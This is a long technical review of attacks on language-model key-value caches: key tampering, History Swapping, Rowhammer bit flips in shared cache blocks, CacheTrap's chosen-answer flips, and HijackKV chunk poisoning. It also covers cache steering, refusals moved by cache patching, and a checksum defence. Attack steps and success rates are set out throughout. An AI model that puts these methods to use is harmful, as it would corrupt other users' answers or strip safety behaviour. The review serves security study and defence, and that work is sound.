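In October, Hossain and colleagues presented malicious token injection, which changes the keys of tokens already in the cache without adding tokens or changing the values. The attack can add a random number to each entry of a key (noise), set the whole key to zero (zeroing), or change the key's direction but not its length (rotation).

A token still receives attention after its key is zeroed. In the two-token example from the first section, changing the first key from 2 to 0 makes both scores 0. The model still uses the first token's value but now gives each token half the weight, so the output falls from 0.76 to 0.

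The largest losses came from noise with a standard deviation of 5.0, far above the maximum of 0.2 in the researchers' list of settings. On SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage, the score fell from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 69.5%, still well above the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers don't name the model behind these two results. It may not be one that generates answers, because they changed the third layer, as they did in separate tests on DistilBERT, a small model that classifies text and keeps no cache.

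Other tests showed smaller effects. When Hossain and colleagues altered the cached states of documents retrieved to answer a question, a score for how well the evidence supported the answer fell from 0.325 to 0.287. Altering states before retrieval or while the answer was being written barely changed the score. Agents, which work through a task in several steps, did as well as before, but the test could hardly have shown a decline because the model succeeded a third of the time in one agent framework, with or without the attack, and never in the other.

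The researchers measured how much accuracy the model lost, not whether it gave an answer the attacker chose. They also describe an optimised version, which adjusts a key in small steps towards an objective the attacker sets. This could in principle direct the model's answer, but they do not report how often it did.

The researchers also tried three lightweight defences: clearing part of the cache at intervals, masking random entries and averaging states over time. Llama 2 7B scored 60% with each defence, but it also scored 60% under attack without one. They count that score as no loss, so the test can't show whether the defences work.

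### Replacing part of a conversation's history

History Swapping, which *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* introduced in November 2025, overwrites cached states with others that the same model computed for a different text. The replacement represents a coherent passage, so the model can continue fluently from it. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker runs the model on a prompt about the target topic and records the cache.
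2. The attacker waits until the victim's answer reaches a chosen length.
3. The attacker overwrites the most recent part of the victim's cache with the same number of positions from the beginning of the recorded cache.
4. The model continues the answer from the altered cache. The prompt and the text already on the user's screen stay the same.

In the experiments, the user asked for a technical explanation of espresso extraction, and the recorded cache came from a request to explain the life cycle of a star. If the espresso prompt takes up 20 tokens and the swap comes after 819 tokens of the answer, the cache holds 839 positions. A 50% swap overwrites the last 419 and leaves the first 420, which include the user's question and the first 400 tokens of the answer.

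The user's question therefore survives every swap in the study. The inserted block starts at the beginning of the recorded cache, so it contains the attacker's question about stars. When the model computes its next token, it attends to a question about espresso, part of an answer, a question about stars, and the beginning of another answer. This resembles typing a second question into the middle of the conversation, except that a filter that scans text would not detect it. The researchers did not compare the attack with inserting the same words as text, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the second question.

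The published algorithm also copies the states unchanged. Qwen3, the model family used in the experiments, encodes each token's position in its key. Position-independent reuse corrects these positions, but the algorithm doesn't, so the inserted keys keep their positions from the recorded text, which overlap with those of the espresso conversation. This could explain some of the runs that broke down, though the study didn't test it.

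### Sixty-four topic changes in 324 runs

The researchers used four Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They limited answers to 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, made the swap after 20%, 40% or 60% of that length, and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the cached positions. They overwrote every layer, the first quarter of the layers or the last quarter. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations, which matches the number of runs in the paper. The paper lists the layer settings differently, but only three distinct settings fit its totals.

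To detect a change of topic, the researchers used an embedding model and a statistical topic model to compare each 60-token stretch of an answer with collected texts about coffee and about stars. They found clear topic changes in 64 runs, which they report as about 20% of the total. All 64 were among the runs that overwrote every layer. If the runs were split equally among the three layer choices, 108 overwrote every layer, and the attack changed the topic in 59% of those. The table shows how many of the nine full-layer runs for each model and length changed topic.

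| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 of 27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 of 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 14 of 27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 of 27 |
| All models | 15 of 36 | 28 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 64 of 108 |

The column for 4,096 tokens probably understates the effect. Most answers in that group ended on their own at around 2,000 tokens, and three quarters had ended by token 2,139. A swap at 60% of 4,096 tokens would come at about token 2,458, after most answers had ended. In that case only six of the nine runs for each model could have changed topic, and no model has more than six that did. If the 12 runs with the latest swap never received it, excluding them gives an overall rate of 64 of 96, or two thirds.

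The rate may also be low in short answers because the swaps came earlier and replaced fewer positions, as few as about 56, and because a change that took several hundred tokens to appear might not have shown before the limit. The models differ little. Each setting was apparently run once, so gaps of one or two runs could be due to chance.

### Immediate, partial and delayed redirection

The 64 topic changes took three forms. In some runs the model switched to stars straight after the swap and stayed there. In others it switched, then alternated between coffee and stars. In the third group it continued about coffee for a long stretch, then switched abruptly. The researchers don't report how many runs fell into each group. They also describe runs in which the output became repetitive or nonsensical without moving to the new topic, even though the inserted states came from coherent text.

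In three runs, the effect of a swap was hard to predict and did not grow steadily with its size. All three used Qwen3 8B with a limit of 2,048 tokens and a swap at about token 819 in every layer, and they differed only in the share of positions replaced. When the researchers replaced 25% of the positions, the model continued with espresso for about 800 tokens, then moved to stars and closed with a conclusion that mentioned both. With 50%, it repeated patterns such as "1000" until it reached the limit. With 75%, it immediately turned to nebulae, supernovae and black holes.

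In the 75% run, the model wrote a long passage on stars but still produced a table of espresso variables and their effects near the end. Other runs ended with the same table, whether or not the topic had changed. The researchers conclude that the model forms some of its plan for the answer early, and that this plan survives in the part of the cache the attack doesn't overwrite. An attacker who swaps cached states late in an answer can therefore change the topic of the next few hundred tokens without controlling how the answer ends.

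### Which layers matter

In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, only overwriting all the layers redirected generation. No run that overwrote only the first or last quarter of the layers changed topic. The paper's conclusion reports this correctly, but its introduction states that overwrites in later layers can "consistently redirect generation", which the results don't support.

Changes to the last layers did have a smaller effect. In one run, the researchers overwrote 75% of the positions in the last quarter of Qwen3 14B's layers while the model was writing the eighth item of a numbered list. It then numbered the next items 6, 7 and 8 again. Overwriting the same share of positions in the first quarter of the layers left the list intact. The later layers seem to help the model keep track of its place in the text.

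None of the 324 runs overwrote the middle layers alone. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, did so with Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the model to answer as a terse emergency nurse and replaced its cached states with those of a run in which it played an anxious coding student. Then they counted phrases typical of the student, such as "um" and "oh no", per 100 words:

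| Layers replaced | Student phrases per 100 words | What the text was like |
|---|---|---|
| Early (1–8) | 0.3 | Fluent, on the subject, no sign of the student |
| Middle (9–20) | 15.5 | Varied vocabulary |
| Late (21–31) | 10.5 | Most repetitive of all |
| All | 24.8 | Repeated phrases such as "three months, three months" |

In this test, replacing only the middle layers was enough to transfer the new personality, and replacing every layer made the text worse. The comparison with History Swapping is loose, because Sun, Lu and colleagues replaced the states at every step of the answer instead of once. They also used one pair of personalities, one question about a failed sourdough starter and ten answers of up to 50 tokens. Garbled text may contain more hesitation, so counting "um" could overstate the transfer. Still, the 324 runs do not show that an attacker has to overwrite every layer.

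The same researchers shuffled the cached positions or shifted them by one to five places, without adding any of the student's states. The student's phrases didn't appear, as one would expect if a change can direct an answer only by supplying content.

### Changing a word is different from changing a conclusion

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found that overwriting only the cached states of the word that states a fact usually fails to change the model's decision when the model answers directly. Li gave models a rule, for example that a customer may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", along with an order's status. After prefill, Li replaced only the cached states of the status with those of a different status, and the models still decided according to the original one.

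The model applies the rule while it processes the prompt, before decode, and stores the conclusion in the states of later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks. The decision then depends on those states. In one test, replacing the states at the eight most influential later positions recovered 74% to 79% of the effect of a full change, while replacing those at eight random positions recovered at most 3.5%. When Li inserted the states for the opposite conclusion, the decision matched them and contradicted the status still in the prompt. The results held for models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families.

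When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, however, it attended to the status field again, and editing that field's states was enough to change the decision. The states an attacker would have to change therefore depend on how the model answers. Li's aim was to save compute by updating prompts without recomputing them, and the paper presents no attack. But the false conclusions show directed output more clearly than a change of topic does, because each decision had a right answer and the edit led the model to the wrong one.

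### How precise an edit can be

Researchers controlling models for ordinary purposes have edited caches more precisely than the attackers in either 2025 study. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) presents cache steering, a method meant to make small models reason step by step without retraining them or changing the prompt.

They first wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. Both contained example questions with answers, but only one of the pair showed the reasoning behind the answers. They ran the model on both, took the cached key and value of the last token in each, and averaged the differences over many pairs. The result is a direction in the space of keys and another in the space of values, called S_k and S_v, which represent reasoning aloud. For a new prompt, they let the model finish prefill and then changed the states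 of one token at every layer:

new key = old key + c_k × S_k

new value = old value + c_v × S_v

The numbers c_k and c_v set the strength of the edit. After the edit, the model generated its answer as usual. In an 8,000-token prompt, the edit would change about one part in 8,000 of the cache.

This lengthened Llama 3.1 8B's average answer from 156 tokens to 297, while adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lengthened it only to 175. The effect on accuracy was mixed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 45.0%, the same as with the added words. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

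In a further test, Belitsky and colleagues made five directions, each from examples of a different reasoning style, and applied them to a 360-million-parameter model on 20 questions. The model answered in the intended style 95% of the time for numbered steps and for chains of cause and effect, 90% for analogies, 35% for a strategy followed by its execution, and 15% for deductions with labels in square brackets. The researchers suspect that the model had seen little text in the bracketed style during training. If so, this kind of edit works best when it relies on something the model can already do.

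Keys are more sensitive than values to the strength of the edit. In tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, Belitsky and colleagues got the best accuracy with a strength of 0.3 for keys and about 6 for values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Editing both keys and values reduced the share of coherent output to 27%, so the researchers changed only the values, which don't encode position. Hossain and colleagues' attack, which changed only keys and caused damage, fits this pattern. In both models tested in *Knowledge Packs*, the whole effect came from the middle third of the layers.

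A later method adds states instead of altering them. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned short texts, such as a description of a personality, into extra keys and values at a few layers. In dialogues of up to 24 turns, they could change an assistant's manner halfway through without changing the visible transcript. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the answers matched the new manner more closely than when the instructions were in the prompt (0.82 against 0.44 on the researchers' scale), but a judge rated their quality lower (7.8 against 8.5 out of 10). The method needs serving software modified to include a separate attention path, so someone who could only overwrite entries in a store couldn't use it in this form.

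All these researchers controlled the model and chose when to intervene. An attacker would need a copy of the model to prepare the edit, which is easy to get for open models and hard for proprietary ones, and would need to know which token's states they were changing. Neither Belitsky and colleagues nor Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested an edit on someone else's server. Their results matter for security because they show that small, deliberate edits can leave an answer fluent and on the user's subject. A user who asks about espresso will notice an answer about black holes, but probably won't notice if the assistant reasons by analogy or takes on a slightly different manner.

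### One pair of topics and assumed access

History Swapping has so far been tested only narrowly. The researchers used one harmless user prompt, one harmless target topic and models from one family, and every conversation had a single turn. They turned off the models' reasoning mode and did not compress the cache or store it at low precision, though many operators do. They ask whether an attack that seemed to fail might surface in a later turn.

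They also assumed write access to the cache instead of obtaining it, running the experiments on their own models with the swap built into the generation loop. Hossain and colleagues likewise changed the keys inside their own programs. A real attacker would have to find the right conversation among many, know how the server arranges the cached states and overwrite them at the right moment.

History Swapping is harder to time than other kinds of tampering because it changes an answer already in progress. The cached states for that answer normally sit in accelerator memory. Copies in a store or on a transfer link are easier to reach, but they usually hold the prompt or earlier turns of a conversation, and they would come into use just before the first token of an answer. The experiments include no swap that early; the earliest came after about 200 tokens.

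Zhang and colleagues note that both attacks need system-level access, as does an attack that flips single bits in cached values. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), reading and writing whole stretches of the cache is a stronger capability than causing one hardware fault. The two 2025 studies are therefore better evidence of how a model reacts to a changed cache than of how likely anyone is to change it.

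### Refusals and harmful requests

The experiments on History Swapping and malicious token injection did not test whether a changed cache can make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. This matters because a model's safety training works partly through how the model processes the prompt, and an attacker might care more about suppressing a refusal than changing the subject.

The closest evidence comes from a study of how fine-tuning works. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned versions of three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One version was trained to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Others were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well. The researchers then had the original model generate answers from the trained version's cached states, and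 the trained version generate answers from the original's.

Refusal transferred with the cache. The original model, whose parameters had not changed, refused harmless requests when it used the trained version's cached states, and the trained version mostly stopped refusing when it used the original's. Harmful answers also transferred, though less completely. The Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none on its own and 4.8% when it used the trained version's cache. For the 4.8% figure, the researchers took the states for both the prompt and the answer from the trained version, so the two models had to run side by side. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly did not transfer.

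Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially in the system prompt, which many users share, and in the markers that separate the user's text from the answer. The experiment induced refusals of harmless requests and removed refusals that the researchers had trained into the model. It did not test whether an attacker could remove an ordinary model's refusal of a dangerous request.

Loos and Eberle cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who found that a fine-tuned model can lose intended safety behaviour when it works from the original model's cache. In that case the cache is reused to save computation, and no attacker is involved. Compression can have a similar side effect, and *AnchorKV* (2026) proposes a way to compress caches without weakening refusals. It also describes an earlier defence, RobustKV, which removes the roughly 20% of cached tokens that receive the least attention, because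 the harmful request in a prompt written to evade safety training tends to be among them. Removing cached states can therefore make a model more or less likely to comply with a harmful request, depending on which ones the server removes.

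## Bit flips in shared cache blocks, 2025–2026

History Swapping assumes that the attacker can read and write the cache. Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, can let an attacker change cached states without that access. Since 2025, researchers have used it to flip bits on Nvidia graphics cards, in memory that the attacking program isn't allowed to write to. If one of those bits belongs to the cached states of a popular system prompt, every request that uses the prompt reads the altered number.

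### How Rowhammer works

Accelerator memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row of cells at a fixed interval, 32 milliseconds for the GDDR6 in many graphics cards. Opening a row to read it disturbs the rows on either side and makes their cells leak faster. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose its charge, and its bit flips. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured the minimum number of openings needed to flip a bit on four Nvidia workstation cards, and found it was between 12,300 and 15,800. The program only reads its own memory, but the neighbouring row may belong to another customer.

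Chip makers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a few rows at once, so attackers also read many decoy rows to overwhelm them. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such attack on a separate graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card, but none on the A100, a data-centre card, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

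### What one flipped bit does to a cached number

By default, vLLM stores cached states in the model's own number format, which is often bfloat16. A bfloat16 number has 16 bits. Bit 15 gives the sign, bits 14 to 7 give the exponent E, and bits 6 to 0 give the mantissa M:

value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 128)

The number 0.75 has E = 126 and M = 64. Flipping its lowest bit raises M to 65 and the value to about 0.754. Flipping the highest exponent bit raises E to 254 and the value to about 2.6 × 10³⁸, close to the largest number the format can hold.

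A 16-token cache block of Qwen3-8B contains about 1.2 million 16-bit numbers, or 19 million bits. vLLM keeps one copy of a shared block and looks it up by its text, so the server keeps reusing the block after a bit flips. The model also attends to the shared prompt while it processes the user's own text, so the error spreads to the new states, which the server caches as usual.

### Simulated flips in 2,400 trials

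Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated bit flips in software. They recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to requests that shared a system prompt filling six blocks, then flipped one bit of one cached value in those blocks and sent the same requests again. They chose the bit position and picked the block, layer, head, token and entry at random. The model always took its most probable token, and in 60 trials without a flip the two sets of answers matched exactly, so any difference came from the flip.

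The researchers ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bit positions, with 2 to 32 requests at a time. The table shows six of the positions and how each flip would change the number 0.75. "Collapsed" means every answer in the trial changed and had almost nothing in common with the original.

| Bit | Part of the number | 0.75 would become | Answers changed | Collapsed trials (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
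| 0 | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.754 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 | 43% | 0 |
| 7 | Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | 45% | 0 |
| 12 | Third-highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57% | 24 |
| 14 | Highest exponent bit | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | 92% | 127 |
| 15 | Sign | −0.75 | 46% | 0 |

At 13 of the 16 positions (bits 0 to 11 and the sign), fewer than 1% of trials collapsed, and the altered answers read normally. In one example, the model suggested labelling a drawing of an atom "Hydrogen" or "Helium" before the flip and "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" after it. Only flips of bits 12, 13 and 14 regularly produced gibberish. Flipping bit 12 or 13 shrinks a number like 0.75 almost to zero but multiplies a number that is at least 2 by billions, which may explain why those flips ruined some answers and not others.

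Yamamoto and Matsuura ran two groups of requests with different system prompts and flipped a bit in one group's cache blocks. The other group's answers did not change in any of the 120 trials, so an operator who compares the service's overall quality before and after a flip may notice little.

They also tested whether the damage fades, using Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's output. In each of 240 runs, they flipped one bit and sent 100 more requests, 24,000 in total. The share of changed answers stayed constant, at about half for the highest mantissa bit and the sign bit. For the highest exponent bit, it was 91% with Qwen3-8B and 100% with the Llama model. The server never evicted the damaged block, but each block served only 100 requests, so the experiment doesn't show how long a damaged block survives on a busy server.

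All these bit flips were in cached values. Yamamoto and Matsuura left keys for later work. Changing a key could do a different kind of damage because it shifts the attention weight of every token the model attends to.

### How many changed answers are wrong

A bit flip can change an answer without making it wrong, and rounding alone can also change answers. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (November 2026), the same researchers, again using Qwen3-8B, flipped the highest mantissa bit or the sign at 30 random places in a shared prompt and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The table gives the results for the mantissa bit, and those for the sign were nearly the same.

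| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 13% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

A program can be written in many ways that pass the tests, so a change usually does no harm. A trivia answer is a few words long and seldom changes, but when it does, it is usually wrong. The 59% is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected answers such as "Tamar River" when the expected answer was "Tamar". When the researchers checked the answers themselves, they got 47%.

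Grouping requests into different batches, without a bit flip, changed 11% of the programming answers but made none wrong. It made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip. A flip therefore does more harm than ordinary variation, but the difference on the multiple-choice questions is about two percentage points.

Nearly all the harm fell on questions that the undamaged model sometimes gets wrong, which the researchers identified by asking it each question 16 times. On the trivia set, 11% of the questions produced at least one wrong answer, and these questions accounted for every harmful change. The damage on a real service would therefore depend on how often users ask such questions. The resulting errors look like ordinary mistakes, although nearly half of the harmful multiple-choice answers also lacked a required closing tag, which a simple format check would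 catch.

In one test, the operator's shared prompt forbade medical advice, and the researchers sent 100 borderline requests, such as questions about a symptom. With 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, the model refused as instructed but then made a medical claim anyway, for instance that a stiff neck could come from a pillow. All the violations came from two of the 100 requests. A flip can therefore weaken an instruction in a system prompt, but it is far from a reliable way to remove one.

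### CacheTrap and chosen answers

A random flip gives the attacker no control over the model's output. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) looked for single flips that make a model give a chosen answer to any question. They assume the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's model but not its parameters or training data. This assumption is realistic when a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps its version private, because the attacker can search for suitable flips on the public original.

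The search has three stages:

1. The attacker runs the public model on ordinary text and finds the layers that change the spread of the numbers most. An error there is likely to have a large effect.
2. In those layers, the attacker looks at the cached value of the last prompt token and ranks its entries by how large they are across 100 sample questions.
3. The attacker flips a bit in each of the top entries, one at a time, and records which answer the model then gives. For each possible answer, they keep the flip that produces it most often.

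Searching the public model for the best positions to flip bits takes minutes and needs no training. The results carry over to fine-tuned versions because the entries that are large in the public model are also large in those versions. Al Nahian and colleagues found the same best positions with two different sets of sample questions, and these positions also worked on models fine-tuned for other tasks.

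They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice science questions and a task of sorting questions by type. With the right flip, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in at least 97% of cases and usually in all of them. Without a flip the model behaved normally, since nothing else had changed. For one answer on Llama 3.1 8B, they found 17 positions that each worked at least 98% of the time, so an attacker would not depend on one particular memory cell.

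Steering the model's choice of label is much easier than steering free text, because the model chooses among only four to six labels. A flip that makes one cached number enormous can push the model towards the same label whatever the question. The experiments don't show that a single flip could make a chatbot write a particular sentence.

The method also fits shared prompts poorly. It changes the last token before the answer, which is normally at the end of one user's prompt, and it became less reliable when the researchers moved the flip to earlier tokens. A system prompt comes at the beginning, often thousands of tokens earlier. So far, researchers have shown precise control over one request's answer and uncontrolled damage to many, but not precise control over many.

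### Has anyone physically hit a chosen cache block?

Yamamoto and Matsuura assumed that an attacker could flip any chosen bit, and neither of their papers includes a physical attack. Most of the *CacheTrap* results also come from simulated flips, but the paper's latest version reports a physical attack on an A6000 GPU. The researchers hammered the GPU's memory while Llama 3.1 8B was processing a prompt. Prefill took about 226 milliseconds, long enough to produce a flip, which took 23 to 32 milliseconds. They report that the model then gave the attacker's chosen answer every time, for all four possible answers.

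That would be the first physical bit flip in a chosen cached value, but the account leaves it unclear what the attack achieved. It describes the flipped bit both as bit 15 and as the highest exponent bit, but bit 15 is the sign bit in the 16-bit format it names. The only repeatable flip for which it gives a memory address was in bit 0 of a byte, which by the usual numbering is part of the mantissa.

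Even if the reported result holds, the experiment affected only the short-lived cache of a single request. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* lists three requirements for attacking a shared prompt. The attacker must learn that the prompt is in the cache, which timing attacks can reveal; flip the right bit, which researchers have done for some bit positions; and place the flip in a long-lived prefix block, which nobody has demonstrated.

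The attacker has to get the victim's data onto a suitable memory cell, which is hard because the weak cells in a chip are in fixed places and each flips in only one direction. Al Nahian and colleagues did so by influencing where the card placed a new request's cache. vLLM reserves one large buffer for all its blocks when it starts, which gives an attacker less influence over placement. Rowhammer also affects only rows close to those the attacker can read, and most rows in a large buffer probably have neighbours that belong to vLLM.

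### More flips per gigabyte

A shortage of weak cells was another obstacle until 2026. Lin and colleagues compared published attacks on the A6000:

| Attack | Flipped bits per GB of memory |
|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488 |

Earlier attacks opened the rows next to the target only about as often as the decoy rows, partly because graphics cards merge repeated reads of the same row. Lin and colleagues found a way to prevent the merging. They also found that the chip's built-in defence acts far less often than others had assumed, so they could use fewer decoys and open the rows next to the target several times more often. On four workstation cards, they flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per GB.

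At the rate reported in *GPUHammer*, about one Qwen3-8B cache block in 28 would contain a weak cell. At the *GPUThor* rate on the same card, a block would contain about 250 on average. Most would be in the wrong place for an attacker to force a chosen answer, but an attacker who only wants to damage answers could use many of them.

Such an attacker has a better target, though, in the card's page tables, which record what memory belongs to each program. A flip there can give the attacker read and write access to all of the card's memory. On the four cards, with error correction off, this took Lin and colleagues about a minute from start to finish. The attacker could then overwrite whole blocks of the cache, as History Swapping assumes, or change the model itself. Hammering a cached value directly makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants to leave the model's parameters untouched or can't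 reach the page tables.

### Error-correcting memory

According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, Nvidia responded to *GPUHammer* by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. Lin and colleagues concluded from their tests that Nvidia's version adds one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three can look like a single error, causing it to change the wrong bit.

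ECC stopped earlier attacks because they never flipped two bits close enough together, but *GPUThor* did. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues attacked four sections of an A6000's memory and caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it did not detect. The detected errors occur about once an hour, and each one stops every program on the card and forces a reset. The researchers also used both kinds of error to take over the host computer, after about four days of preparation. ECC therefore turns nearly all silent corruption of the cache into crashes, which operators notice.

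Many operators run without error-correcting code (ECC). ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, according to Lin and colleagues, and Al Nahian and colleagues cite slowdowns of 3% to 10% for machine-learning work. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on.

According to OSG (2026), a network for research computing, Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026 and the attack has no CVE number. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the exploit code would become public on 15 November.

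The known attacks still don't work on every card. Lin and colleagues flipped no bits on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried or on cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the A100 and many other data-centre accelerators use. The most exposed services run on workstation cards that lack ECC and are shared with strangers. A large provider that uses HBM cards and doesn't rent out space on them faces little risk from the attacks published so far.

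### A checksum when the scheduler reuses a block

Yamamoto and Matsuura also built a defence into vLLM, in about 100 lines of code. When a block is full, the server stores a SHA-256 hash of its cached numbers across all layers with the block's record. Whenever a new request matches the block, the scheduler hashes the numbers again and compares the two hashes. If they differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the prompt.

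The checksum caught all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 checks on undamaged blocks. Speed was the same within measurement error, at 13.8 tokens per second with the checksum and 13.7 without. The test handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and accelerator share memory. On an ordinary server, the processor would have to fetch 2.25 MiB from the accelerator for every block it checks. A 2,000-token system prompt fills 125 blocks, so checking it separately for each of 100 requests a second would mean moving almost 30 GB a second. Hashing on the accelerator would avoid the transfer, but the researchers have not built that version.

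The scheduler checks a block shortly before the accelerator reads it, so a bit that flips in between goes unnoticed for that batch of requests, until the next check finds it. If a flip makes 3.8% of answers wrong, as on the multiple-choice questions, 10,000 requests that read the damaged block would produce about 380 wrong answers without the checksum, and about one with the checksum and batches of 32.

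A few errors could outlast that batch. The server computes the first checksum only after the model has finished writing the block, so a block with a bit flipped before then would still match its checksum. And if the model processes a user's text with a damaged system prompt block, the resulting blocks get valid checksums. Discarding the damaged block would not remove them, and a user who continues the conversation could still receive answers based on them.

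Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's developers on 8 April 2026 and included a patch. The developers declined the patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. The researchers first rated the weakness 1.8 out of 10 for severity, then raised the score to 5.3 in November. They raised it because a co-located customer can cause the flip from software, and a flip in the highest exponent bit can make a service unusable for everyone with the same prompt. They kept the integrity rating at low because the attacker cannot choose which answers go wrong or what the wrong answers contain.

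## Poisoning through reused text chunks and reasoning traces, July–October 2026

Yamamoto and Matsuura's checksum detects changes made to a block's numbers after the model wrote them, but it can't detect a harmful state that the model computed itself, because the server takes the checksum from that state. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed how an ordinary customer can make a server compute and keep such a state, using an attack they call HijackKV. The customer sends a request that puts their own text before a passage other people also use, such as a company's answers to common questions. The model attends to the customer's text while it processes the passage, so that text influences the passage's cached states. A server that uses position-independent reuse stores these states under the passage's words alone and loads them for the next person whose prompt contains the passage.

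The passage in the attacker's request is identical to the one in the victim's prompt, so the match would pass both a SHA-256 key check and a direct comparison of tokens. The attacker needs neither write access to the cache nor two different texts with the same key. In October, Zhu and colleagues published a related attack, R²ECAP, on systems that cache the states of a model's earlier reasoning.

### What a chunk's key leaves out

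KV(B | A) denotes the cached keys and values of a passage B that the model computed with the text A before it. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so KV(B | A) depends only on A and B. If a victim's prompt consists of some text P followed by B, a fresh computation would give KV(B | P).

Prefix caching: the server reuses KV(B | A) only if A = P, so KV(B | A) = KV(B | P)

Position-independent reuse: the server reuses KV(B | A) whenever B matches, so in general KV(B | A) ≠ KV(B | P)

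With prefix caching, every token that influenced the reused states also appears in the victim's prompt, whatever text the attacker sends. Position-independent reuse lets the attacker influence those states through A, which the attacker chooses and which appears nowhere in the victim's prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' description, prefix caching requires two texts to match from position 1, whereas position-independent reuse accepts a match between positions a to b of one text and positions m to n of the other. Prefix caching is the special case in which a and m are both 1, so no text comes before the match.

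A server could close the gap by including A in the lookup key, as a chained hash does, but that would turn chunk reuse back into prefix caching. It could also process every passage on its own and store the resulting cache, which depends only on the passage's words, so an attacker who can't change those words can't change the states. *QCFuse* (2026), a paper on reusing the caches of retrieved documents, describes such a design, which computes the chunks' caches before serving any requests. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack applies less to such systems. It is better suited to servers that store chunk states computed while processing users' requests.

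### How the attacker prepares the text

The attacker picks a passage B, a question that people are likely to ask about it and a wrong answer. They search for a short text p that makes the wrong answer as likely as possible when the model uses KV(B | p). The search runs on the attacker's own computer with a copy of the model. It starts from arbitrary tokens. In each round, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would help, tries some of them and keeps the best. Zhang and colleagues used a 32-token text and 250 rounds. The finished text is a string of unrelated words and symbols.

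In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, the optimised text produced the attacker's answer every time, while 32 random tokens never did. A short instruction worked in 17.5% of cases, and a passage of roughly 100 tokens containing false information worked in 23.5%. Plain language placed before a document can therefore influence the document's cached states, but not reliably.

The attacker must know that the server reuses chunks across users. They don't need to know its chunk size or recomputation method, and they can't read or write the cache. Zhang and colleagues consider both an attacker who has a copy of the same model, which is realistic for open models, and one who prepares the text on a different model. The attacker has to guess what victims will ask, though not word for word. When the researchers rephrased each question in five ways, the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

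### How often the model gave the attacker's answer

Zhang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four question-answering sets, two general and two medical, and had a language model write a wrong answer for each question. They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3.1, Ministral and Qwen3. By default, 30% of the victim's context came from poisoned states, and the server recomputed 10% of the reused tokens. The table gives averages over the three models and four sets.

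| Server's method | Accuracy without an attack | Answer changed in any way | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 79% | – | – |
| Reuse without recomputation | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| Recomputing random tokens | 69% | 93% | 90% |
| EPIC (recomputes the start of each chunk) | 74% | 93% | 87% |
| CacheBlend | 75% | 93% | 88% |

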